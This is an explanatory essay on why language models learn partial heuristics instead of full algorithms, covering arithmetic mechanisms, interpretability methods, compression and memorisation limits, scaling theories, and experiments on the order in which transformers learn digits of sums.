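# Why language models learn heuristics from their training data, and why those heuristics can surprise people

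## Background: prediction, lookup tables, heuristics and algorithms

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. Its developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the predictions fit a very large body of text. Nobody writes down the rules that the network ends up using, so researchers have to investigate what it has learned. A model that completes sums correctly may have stored the sums from its training text in a kind of lookup table, may carry out the algorithm that children learn at school, or may combine many partial rules that each narrow the answer down and together usually produce the right one. For simple arithmetic, the evidence favours the partial rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced the answers of several models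 to what they call a "bag of heuristics".

### From a prompt to a score for every token

Text reaches a model as tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a punctuation mark or a number. Most developers build the vocabulary with a scheme such as byte pair encoding, which gives frequent strings of characters their own tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) points out that such schemes serve to compress text and are poorly suited to numerals, because a digit's meaning depends on its place in the number.

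Language models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. Llama 3 and the recent open GPT models have a single token for every number of up to three digits. Qwen models split each number into digits, and *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) lists Gemma and Mistral as doing the same. The choice affects how much of an answer the model must produce at once. Given the prompt "47 + 25 =", a model with multi-digit tokens has to produce 72 in one pass through the network, whereas a digit-by-digit model produces the 7 first and, as *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) explains, can leave the 2 for the next pass. Producing the 7 still depends on the final digits, because the tens digits 4 and 2 add up to 6 and the carry from 7 + 5 raises it to 7.

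In next-token prediction, a model takes the tokens so far and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The same loop produces the answer to an addition problem and the text of an essay. During training, the correct next token is the one that comes next in the training text. A model's training distribution is the mix of text it trains on, including how often each kind appears. For example, it may contain much more news prose than long division.

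Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer starts by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers known as its embedding. From then on every position in the prompt has a running internal state, the residual stream, which the layers of the network revise one after another. They revise it by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step at layer ℓ in a form that comes to this, leaving out a rescaling operation:

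state after layer ℓ = state before layer ℓ + attention output + feed-forward output

The final state is therefore the embedding plus everything the layers have added to it. Because the state is a sum, researchers can ask how much a single component contributed to an answer.

Attention moves information between positions. The model computes its prediction from the last position, which in "47 + 25 =" holds the equals sign. The embedding of an equals sign contains no information about 47 or 25, so attention has to move that information to the last position. In the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, very few attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) mattered for arithmetic, and each copied information from one operand or operator to the last position.

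The feed-forward layers, also known as MLP layers, work on each position separately. They consist of neurons, each of which activates on certain inputs and adds a fixed vector to the internal state, scaled by how strongly it activates. Barez and colleagues write that attention "primarily" routes and combines information, while feed-forward layers "often" transform it and retrieve facts.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the final position by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, so a lead of a few points in the logits becomes a large lead in probability.

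### Four ways to reach 72

A lookup table stores answers only for the inputs it lists. It can complete "47 + 25 =" only if it contains the entry 47 + 25 = 72, and that entry doesn't help it complete "47 + 26 =".

A heuristic is a partial rule that links a pattern in the input to a set of likely outputs without carrying out the full correct procedure. In addition, for example, one heuristic might make answers from about 67 to 76 more likely when the first number is just under 50 and the second is near 25. Another might make every answer ending in 2 more likely when the first number ends in 7 and the second in 5.

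An algorithm is a procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a given kind. Column addition is an algorithm for adding whole numbers. To find 47 + 25, it adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes the 2, carries the 1, and then adds 4, 2 and the carried 1 to get 7, so the answer is 72.

The two heuristics can identify 72 together but not separately, since any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 2. Suppose the vocabulary is the hundred numbers from 0 to 99, all starting with a logit of 0, and each heuristic adds 5 to the logit of every number it favours. With only one heuristic, ten numbers tie for first place and 72 has a probability of about 9 per cent. With both, 72 has a logit of 10, eighteen other numbers have 5, and the probability of 72 rises to about 89 per cent. The calculation involves no carrying, and the order of the two heuristics makes no difference.

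Memorisation means storing particular training examples so that the model can reproduce them. Generalisation means behaving correctly on inputs that were not in the training data. Heuristics generalise too, so generalisation does not prove that a model has found the algorithm, though people often treat it as proof. The last-digit rule works on 8,347 + 6,125 whether or not that sum appeared in training, and the two rules together give the answer to many sums that no table contains.

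On a familiar sum, all four mechanisms can produce 72. The table retrieves it, and the algorithm computes it. The size rule will produce it without answer options if 72 is the most common answer near 70 in the training text. The last-digit rule will pick it on a multiple-choice test if the other options end in 1, 4 and 8. Even a page of correct answers could therefore come from any of the four. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

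In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions and did well on pictures like those in its training set. Its developers then noticed that it tended to call a lesion malignant when there was a ruler in the picture. Rulers had appeared more often beside malignant lesions in the training photographs, so they were a useful clue there, and the test scores did not show that anything was wrong.

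What separates the mechanisms is how much they have to store, what they do with an unfamiliar sum, and how they go wrong.

| Mechanism | Storage | A sum absent from training | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | One line per sum: 10,000 for all pairs from 0 to 99, a million for 0 to 999 | No stored answer | Arbitrary, wherever a line is missing |
| "About 70" | One entry per pair of size ranges | Roughly the right size | A near miss, such as 71 or 74 |
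| "Ends in 2" | At most 100 pairs of final digits | Right last digit | Wrong by a multiple of ten |
| Column addition | 100 single-digit sums and the carry rule | Right answer at any length | One faulty step spoils every sum that needs it |

A network's softmax gives every token a probability, so if the network had stored a table of sums, a missing entry would look like a guess rather than a blank. A single wrong answer is also little evidence of which method produced it. If a model answers 62 when the correct sum is 72, it may have added the columns correctly except for dropping the carry. It may instead have combined the last-digit rule with a size rule that is too loose, favouring all numbers from 60 to 79 equally and leaving 62 and 72 tied. Testing the model on many sums can distinguish these explanations. Dropping the carry causes errors only when the final digits add up to ten or more,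 and the answer is then always ten too low. The loose size rule can also cause errors when there is nothing to carry, such as answering 79 instead of 69 for 41 + 28.

These tests depend on inputs that are new to the model, which is hard to guarantee when the training text is collected from the whole web. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even one copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's score on it.

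### Tools for looking inside

Different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so researchers also examine the model's internal state. Linear probes and the logit lens only read that state, so they establish correlation. Activation patching and ablation test causation by changing the state and measuring the effect on the output. Attribution graphs need a separate causal test before anyone can rely on them.

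A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from the model's state at one layer and one position. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3 8B to pick the correct result from 1,000 possible answers. The probes succeeded only at the final position, and only from layer 16 onwards. This shows where the answer becomes readable, but not whether later layers use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and recommends them only as a source of hypotheses. A sufficiently flexible probe may even compute the answer itself, for example by adding 47 and 25 to get 72 when the state holds only those two numbers. To guard against this, researchers train the same probe on random labels and check how much better it does on the real ones.

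The **logit lens** shows which tokens would score highest if the model stopped computing after an earlier layer. It applies the unembedding matrix, which the model uses after its last layer, to the earlier layer's state, so it needs no extra training. Early layers typically give a wide spread of candidates, which later layers narrow. But the middle layers may hold information in a format that the unembedding matrix can't decode, so layer 6 may contain something useful even if its top tokens are a jumble. A token that shows up clearly may also have no effect on the model's later computation.

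**Activation patching** replaces some of the activations in one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The researcher runs both, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with the activation at one layer and position replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient to move the answer in this context. Nikankin and colleagues applied the method to arithmetic. They ran prompts such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's output with its output from an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two results changed.

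**Ablation** means switching off a component to see what the model can no longer do. Researchers may set the component's output to zero, or replace it with its average over many inputs or its value on another input. If performance collapses, the component was necessary. Researchers also ablate everything except a chosen set of components to test whether that set is sufficient. A circuit is a subset of components that carries out a particular task. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside their arithmetic circuit with averages, the circuit alone recovered 96 per cent of the model's performance, on a measure based on the logit of the correct answer. That is unusually high. Barez and colleagues put the usual figure at 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour, though the two measures are not directly comparable. If ablating a component has no effect, the component may still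 contribute to the answer, because networks often have redundant pathways.

An **attribution graph** is a diagram of the steps behind one output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the version most widely used at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They train a replacement for the feed-forward layers that is built from features, units that each tend to stand for one recognisable property of the input or of the coming output. Then they trace how strongly each active feature affects later features and the logits. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from those features to one that promotes "DAG".

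The method's weak point is the replacement model. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy cases. For any single prompt, they add correction terms that make the output match exactly, but a matching output does not guarantee a matching mechanism, just as the answer 72 does not show how a model added. They therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by strengthening or suppressing a feature in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph's arrows. The effects mostly match. The method also does not explain the attention patterns, which it takes as given. In the acronym graph, the word "National" appears to have almost no influence on the answer, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its influence runs through attention, which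 the graph does not show.

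## Why learning to predict text favours partial rules

A model can give a higher probability to the right answer to "47 + 25 =" by using a table of sums, a heuristic or column addition. These methods differ in how much they raise that probability relative to the storage and training examples they need. Information theory provides a common unit for comparing them, the bit.

### Prediction as compression

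A code can record a token in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the model gave it in advance. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, one with a probability of one eighth takes three, and one with a probability near one takes almost none. In the earlier example with a vocabulary of a hundred numbers, the answer 72 takes 6.6 bits with neither heuristic, 3.4 bits with one and 0.17 bits with both.

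The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the average of −log₂ p over the training text, where p is the probability the model gives to each actual token, so a lower loss means a shorter code for the text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Claude Shannon's 1948 work and implements it with arithmetic coding. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the slice for the actual token, divides that slice in the same way for the following token, and continues to the end of the text. Then it outputs a binary number inside the last slice. Probable tokens leave wider slices, which take fewer digits to identify. With exact arithmetic, the code for a whole text is at most two bits longer than the sum of −log₂ p over its tokens. A receiver with the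 same model can reverse the steps and recover every token.

The link between loss and code length therefore holds mathematically, however a model arrives at its predictions, but how short a code a particular model achieves has to be measured. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of its size, compared with 32.3 per cent for the common program gzip. Chinchilla 70B, which was trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their size, better than the 58.5 per cent achieved with the image format PNG.

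Those figures leave out the model, which the receiver also needs. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 2 7B takes 14 gigabytes, so including it raises the 8.9 per cent to 1,408.9 per cent. Delétang and colleagues also trained a transformer with only 3.2 million parameters on the first tenth of the same Wikipedia file, and it reached 17.7 per cent with its size included. It more than doubled the size of the photographs, because the patterns that help with Wikipedia don't help with photographs.

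Sender and receiver can also avoid sending the model's parameters. They start from the same untrained network, encode each batch of text with the current network, and then both train on that batch. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) shows that the total code length is then roughly the area under the training loss curve. A rule learned early therefore saves bits for the rest of training. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network, changes the parameters slightly at each step in a direction that lowers the loss on the current batch, so it doesn't directly minimise the total code length.

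### What each rule for addition saves

Suppose a training text contains sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999, with every pair equally likely. There are a million pairs and 1,999 possible answers, and answers near the middle are more common. For example, a thousand pairs add up to 999, but only one adds up to 0. A model that has learned only how common each answer is would have an average loss of about 10.7 bits per answer.

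A size rule that narrows the answer to ten consecutive values, all equally likely, leaves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of uncertainty, so it saves about 7.4 bits. The last-digit rule then picks out one of the ten, as it did for 72. For 613 + 249, if the size rule gives a range from 855 to 864, the answer must be 862, because 3 + 9 ends in 2 and 862 is the only number in that range that does too.

The savings add up whichever rule the model learns first. On its own, the last-digit rule eliminates nine in ten answers and saves the same 3.3 bits, so learning either rule immediately improves the model's predictions.

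The size rule needs a larger table than the other rule. Sorting each operand into 200 bands of five numbers gives 40,000 pairs of bands, and each pair narrows the sum to nine consecutive values. Using 20 bands of fifty numbers reduces the table to 400 entries, but each entry narrows the sum only to about a hundred values.

| Stored rule | Entries | Bits saved per sum | Saving per entry, in thousandths of a bit |
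|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 100 | 3.3 | 33 |
| Size to within a hundred values | 400 | 4.0 | 10 |
| Size to within ten values | 40,000 | 7.4 | 0.18 |
| Every sum | 1,000,000 | 10.7 | 0.011 |

An entry in the last-digit table saves about 3,000 times as many bits on average as an entry in the full table, because one sum in a hundred uses it, while only one in a million uses a given entry in the full table. The last-digit table and the cruder size table together have 500 entries and save 7.4 of the 10.7 bits. A network can probably do better still, because the size of a sum varies smoothly with its operands and doesn't have to be stored as a table. These figures measure how useful the rules are, but don't establish whether gradient descent finds them.

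### Why a model cannot store everything

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can memorise by training it on random text, which has no patterns to learn. They drew sequences of 64 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits. They counted as memorised the difference between the number of bits in the data and the number the trained model needed to encode it. In models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, this difference grew with the size of the dataset until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

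This figure is a lower bound, since training may not find the most compact way to store the data. Estimates also vary with the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the figure with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits with random labels.

Even by the highest of these estimates, the model can't store most of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. If their rate for much smaller networks also holds for this model, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about one two-thousandth of that text.

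For three-digit sums, however, the table would easily fit in a model with billions of parameters. A million answers at 10.7 bits each would fill about 3 million parameters. Four-digit numbers would take about 390 million parameters and five-digit numbers about 48 billion. With shorter numbers, the obstacle to learning the table is a shortage of examples. A training set of 100,000 random three-digit sums would include fewer than a tenth of the million pairs of numbers, but each of the hundred pairs of final digits would appear about a thousand times.

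Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web text, where general patterns do help. Once a dataset was too large for the model to memorise, the loss on new text began to fall and the model memorised less of individual passages. They measured when this change happened, but offer only "one theory" of why, which is that a model with no spare capacity has to share information between examples, and this leads it to general patterns.

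A model that can't keep everything must lose some detail, as a JPEG file loses fine variations in colour. Arithmetic coding with a language model is lossless only because the code records whatever the model failed to predict. The model by itself is a lossy compression of its training text. *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin's essay for general readers, compares a lossless format, which resembles a lookup table, with a lossy one, which has to place inputs with similar uses close together and so can handle new inputs.

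Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked for this loss of detail in the internal states of open models. They estimated how many bits of information a state contains about the input and how many it contains about the text that follows. In their ideal case the two amounts match, because the state keeps nothing about the input that doesn't help with prediction. During the training of OLMo 2 7B, information about the following text rose first. Information about the input then fell, and the model moved towards the ideal. In the 1B version, information about the following text also rose first, but the model later drifted slowly away from the ideal. Across 47 open models, the ratio of the two amounts had a correlation of 0.52 with scores on six benchmarks.

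The result fits the idea that models discard what doesn't help them predict, but it falls short of proving it. The estimates come from 10,000 samples of web text and use at most four tokens of context, and the ideal is a simplified version of the true theoretical bound. As Conklin and colleagues acknowledge, earlier work on small networks found that the second phase can depend on the type of neuron and that networks can generalise without it. The measure also does not identify the kind of rule a model is using, since a last-digit heuristic and the first step of column addition both ignore the difference between 47 and 647.

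### When memorising is the better response

A language model can't work out a minor poet's birth year from patterns in other people's birthdays, so it has to memorize the year to predict it reliably. If a hundred years are equally plausible, memorizing the right one removes 6.6 bits of prediction loss each time it appears. The model only has to store the year once, so if it appears ten times, the total reduction is ten times the space used. By contrast, memorizing a sum barely reduces the loss once heuristics predict it with near certainty. The model may still memorize very common sums such as 2 + 2, particularly early in training.

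Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that for some kinds of data a learner has to memorise even examples it has seen only once. His model concerns classification of data from many subpopulations with long-tailed frequencies, meaning that a few are common and a great many are rare. In a sample of n examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. Memorising the label of such an example improves accuracy on later members of its subpopulation if that subpopulation has a frequency of about 1/n, but gains almost nothing if it is far rarer. The learner can't tell from a single example which case applies, so it has to memorise the useless labels along with the useful ones.

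Feldman's theorem quantifies the error that a learner adds by ignoring rare examples. With 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, about 17 per cent of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. Ignoring them adds about 7 percentage points to the error rate, which would be roughly 15 per cent for the best possible learner with ten classes.

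The proof assumes that the learner can't work out a sizeable share of the labels from the other examples. This holds for facts such as a poet's birth year, but not for sums such as 613 + 249. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets. Memorised examples may also be useful when they don't recur. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare examples it has memorised to handle new cases.

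In language models, memorisation increases with repetition. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, gave Pythia 1B and Amber 7B the first 32 tokens of training sequences and counted the edits needed to turn the next 64 tokens of output into the original. The match improved with the logarithm of the number of repeats. Sequences that an ordinary compression program could shrink were matched more closely and needed fewer repeats. We would expect this if compressible strings take less space to store, though a model may also continue a simple pattern without having stored it.

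More surprisingly, Duan and colleagues found complex sequences that the models had met only once and could still reproduce much later in training. Some seemed to disappear and then came back without another exposure. If training penalised every stored bit, there would be no benefit in storing a string needed only once, but ordinary training has no such penalty, only a limit on the model's capacity. The models may also have seen text similar to some of these sequences more than once. Duan and colleagues excluded only overlaps of 30 tokens or more, and one of their examples is a product disclaimer of a kind that many websites carry.

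### Why the complete algorithm may come late or never

A search for the shortest complete description of addition would select the column method over any large table. But gradient descent has to reach that method through small changes that each lower the loss, and some parts of the method don't lower the loss by themselves.

The tens digit of a sum has 3.3 bits of uncertainty when all ten digits are equally likely. Adding the two tens digits and ignoring the carry leaves two neighbouring candidates, which removes 2.3 bits. Working out whether the final digits produce a carry then removes the last bit. A model that has worked out the carry but not the sum of the tens digits removes no uncertainty, because all ten digits are still equally likely. The heuristic of adding without carrying therefore improves predictions immediately, but working out the carry helps only once the model can add the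 tens digits.

The extreme case is parity, the task of determining whether certain bits of a string contain an odd number of ones. If the answer depends on three bits, a model that uses only two of them does no better than chance. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on 500 parity tasks at once, each with its own three relevant bits out of 100. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped.

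Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, derive an approximate rule for what a network learns next. For each computation, they divide the share of examples that need it by the difficulty of learning it given what the network can already do. Under this rule, the network next learns the computation with the highest ratio. For example, x⁸ may be hard to learn directly but much easier for a network that can already square a number.

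They also show that the frequency of examples can lead a network to learn a shortcut instead of a reusable method. In their experiment, a network could answer a "child" question by building on the answer to a simpler "parent" question or by learning a separate direct rule. The tasks stayed the same while the frequencies changed. When child questions were only 1.1 times as common as parent questions, the network learned the parents first. When they were five times as common, it learned most of the children first, and its loss followed the pattern that direct rules would produce. This is a good demonstration of the effect, although the tasks were artificial ones on strings of bits.

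When adding numbers, the full carry procedure is rarely needed. In only 4.5 per cent of random sums do the final digits produce a carry while the tens digits add up to nine, and each further column that adds up to nine makes the case ten times rarer. A rule that covers only the usual cases therefore adds few bits to the model's prediction loss. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), if a skill takes T relevant tokens to learn and a fraction p of the text is relevant, the training text needs at least T/p tokens. A skill that takes a thousand examples to learn and comes up once in a billion tokens would need at least a trillion tokens.

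A transformer also applies a fixed number of layers to each token. If it adds the columns one after another in a single pass, a long enough chain of carries will need more steps than the transformer has layers. This hardly matters for three-digit sums, but it means a transformer cannot carry out the schoolbook procedure in one pass for arbitrarily long numbers.

Researchers have shown each of these obstacles, by calculation or measurement, in particular settings. Together, the obstacles plausibly explain why large language models trained by gradient descent learn heuristics, but nobody has proved this.

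### Skills in order of the loss they save

Michaud and colleagues turned the idea that models learn the most useful things first into a theory of scaling. Researchers had found that a model's loss falls smoothly, along a power law, as its size or training data grows. The quantization model explains the smooth curve as the sum of many small jumps. It assumes that prediction breaks down into separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which the theory calls quanta, that a model either has or lacks each one, and that it learns them in order of how often they help. It also assumes a power law for their use:

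share of predictions that use the k-th skill ∝ 1/k^(1+α)

Adding up the shares of all the skills that a model has not yet learned gives the loss it could still remove after n skills:

remaining loss ∝ 1/n^α

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, so the loss also follows a power law in model size. These results follow mathematically from the assumptions, including the simplifying assumption that every skill reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it applies.

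As the theory predicts, the parity networks learned the 500 tasks roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly. The evidence from language models is weaker. Across six sizes of Pythia, Michaud and colleagues measured α as about 0.083, so halving the remaining loss would take about 4,200 times as many skills. They then searched for skills in the smallest Pythia by grouping 10,000 correct predictions according to which parameters mattered to each. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numerical sequence. Group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08, but the uncertainty in the slope was at least 0.2.

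On most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes rather than all at once. Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that several skills contribute to one prediction, which would fit a model that uses a bag of heuristics. They also concede that a smooth process with no discrete skills might be the simpler explanation.

Later work has kept the broad idea and disputed the details. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes the parity tasks with equations that, once calibrated on the first skill alone, predict when each skill will appear in a two-layer network. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) object that the quantization model treats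 skills as independent, whereas tasks that combine skills mostly emerge after their components. Minniti and colleagues address the same weakness with a ratio that accounts for one skill making another easier to learn. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to limited data. In its account, model size and the amount of distinct text both limit the number of skills a model can learn, and further passes over the same text add no new rare skills.

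The power law is poor evidence for discrete skills, because other theories produce it too. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses only measurable statistics of the language to predict how fast the loss falls with more data. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives scaling laws from word frequencies, using how vocabulary and information grow as a text gets longer. Neither derivation requires a model to learn one skill at a time.

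## The order in which a network learns its rules

*Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) found that small transformers learn the last digit of a two-number sum last, even though the last-digit table saved far more bits per entry than any other rule.

### Highest digit first

Zhao and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to add four whole numbers, each drawn at random from 0 to 999. Their main model has about 10.6 million parameters and handles numbers one digit at a time. They trained it on a million sums in one of two formats. The plain format writes the answer normally, as in 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. The reverse format writes that answer backwards, as 0471, so the model can add the columns from right to left, computing each carry before the next column needs it.

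In both formats, the model learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and the units. With plain output, it had learned the tens after about 25,000 steps and the units after about 40,000. The reverse format, which should have made column addition easier, slowed training. The order stayed the same when Zhao and colleagues reversed the digits of the inputs, shuffled the digits of the answer, changed the random seed or used sums of only two numbers.

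A few variants behaved differently. With two other methods of encoding each token's position, the model still learned the higher digits in the same order but had not learned the units after two million steps. A transformer whose attention runs in both directions over the text so far improved on the higher digits first, but later became better at the units than the tens.

Networks with 20 million and 100 million parameters learned the digits in the same order, starting with the thousands digit, but needed more steps than the smaller network. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a language model already trained on a broad mix of text. Before fine-tuning, it got none of the sums right. It learned the digits in the same order and still had not reached perfect accuracy after 200,000 steps.

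Zhao and colleagues also treated each answer as a whole number and measured how far it was from the correct one. In the reverse format, the errors formed a bell curve around zero that narrowed during training. The plots extend to 800 on either side in the first 2,000 steps, to 100 at around step 10,000 and to 20 at around step 60,000. They compare the model to an approximation method that grows more precise, but part of this pattern follows from the order of learning. A model that gets the thousands and hundreds digits right and guesses the other two at random will make errors that peak at zero and taper off towards 99 on either side.

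### Why the last digit comes last

Zhao and colleagues explain the order with mutual information, which measures how many bits of uncertainty about one quantity disappear when we learn another. It is zero when the two quantities are independent.

A model can improve its guess at the thousands digit of the answer by using the hundreds digit of a single input. If the first of the four numbers has a 9 in the hundreds place, the total reaches 2,000 about 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 19 per cent if it has a 0 there.

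The units place has no such starting point. Suppose we add two single digits, a simpler case, and the second is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. If the first digit is 7, the sum ends in 7, 8, 9, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, each for exactly one value of the second digit. If the first digit is 2, the sum also ends in each of the ten digits exactly once. Knowing only the first digit therefore doesn't help predict the last digit of the sum, and the mutual information between them is zero. The first digit does help once we also know whether the sum produces a carry.

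| First digit | Last digit of the sum, carry unknown | No carry | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Any of 0 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 0 or 1 |
| 7 | Any of 0 to 9 | 7 to 9 | 0 to 6 |

Once we know the carry, the first digit gives about 0.4 bits of information about the last digit of the sum, averaged over all hundred pairs.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the same holds for four numbers. No single input digit gives any information about the hundreds, tens or units digit of the answer. Once the carry out of a column is known, however, each input digit in that column gives information about the answer's digit there. They suggest that the model first learns the thousands digit, which individual input digits do give information about. Since that digit is the carry out of the hundreds column, the hundreds digits of the inputs then become informative, and the process continues down to the units. The model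 may learn faster in the plain format because it has already written the thousands digit when it reaches the hundreds.

The input digits together determine the last digit completely, but the rule is hard to learn for the same reason as in the parity tasks. With four numbers, knowing three of the units digits still leaves all ten last digits equally likely, so learning the first few pieces of the rule does not reduce the loss.

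Multiplication is a useful check. When one factor is 5, the product must end in 0 or 5, so a single input digit narrows down the product's units digit without any carrying. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit. The networks learned the units digit early, while also learning the others from the highest down.

To test the explanation on addition, they estimated the same mutual information from the model's predictions during training. The value for each digit rose to its level in the data at about the time the model learned that digit. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any model that predicts a digit correctly will reach that level, whatever method it uses.

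Changing the training data gives stronger evidence. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit with a random digit from 0 to 3, the model never learned the lower digits. Random answers might have disrupted training, so they also kept every answer correct and left the thousands digit out of the loss. In the reverse format, the other three digits were still wrong about 90 per cent of the time after 800,000 steps, the same as guessing. Randomising the units digit did not stop the model from learning the higher digits.

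But learning does not always depend on the next digit up. In the reverse format, the model learned the units even when the tens were random. In the plain format, it learned the tens and units even when the hundreds were random, although it took about five times as long. The higher digits clearly help, but not all of these results fit a strict chain from one carry to the next.

### Rules that interfere with each other

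Zhao and colleagues use the term "shattered compositionality" for cases where a model learns the parts of a task in reverse order or all at once, especially when the parts then interfere with each other. Their clearest examples come from comparing and sorting numbers.

In the comparison task, a model had to put >, < or = between two four-digit numbers. It soon learned to compare the thousands digits. At around 200 training steps, it got worse at pairs such as 9157 and 1157, which differ only in that digit. It was then learning to answer "=" when digits matched, and three of the four digits in these pairs match. With more training, it learned to apply both rules correctly.

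The conflict lasted in sorting. A model asked to sort 1000, 6589, 6682 and 9999 would sometimes swap the final digits of the middle two and write 6582 and 6689, neither of which was in the list. These errors affected 6.6 per cent of lists like this one, where the second and fourth digits of the middle numbers are in opposite orders, and 3.6 per cent of lists where they are in the same order. The errors disappeared when the third digits differed, as in 6589 and 6672.

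Addition was much less fragile. Zhao and colleagues took models that got more than 97 per cent of ordinary sums right and tested them on three kinds of sum that are rare in random data.

| Type of sum | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible carry in every column, such as 999 + 999 | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
| Numbers that share their first two digits | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% |
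| Total within 2 of a multiple of 1,000 | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

Zhao and colleagues also looked for similar weaknesses in ten open language models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They lengthened 50 word problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, with up to six extra clauses, each giving another quantity to include in the total. All ten models became less accurate as the problems grew longer. Common mistakes included leaving out a quantity or counting it twice, which the researchers liken to the mixing errors. However, any method has more chances to make a mistake in a longer sum, so the decline is poor evidence for this particular mechanism.

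### Simple statistics before complex ones

The order Zhao and colleagues found fits earlier work on simplicity bias. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on artificial copies of it. The crudest copy kept only each class's average pixel values and how pairs of pixels vary together. For about the first 50 steps, a network trained on this copy classified real photographs as well as one trained on the real photographs. Networks trained on two more realistic copies did so for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. This means that early in training, the network was using only the simplest statistics of the images.

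In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Belrose, Pope and colleagues extended the idea to text. They proved that the counterparts of these pixel statistics are the frequencies of n-grams, or sequences of n tokens. They then generated text that matched only the single-token frequencies in Pythia's training data, and other text that also matched the frequencies of pairs. The loss of Pythia models reached its first low point on the single-token text before the pair text, both within the first few hundred training steps. The loss then rose as the models learned more complex patterns. It later fell again in the larger models, probably because they had learned to infer the statistics of a passage while processing it.

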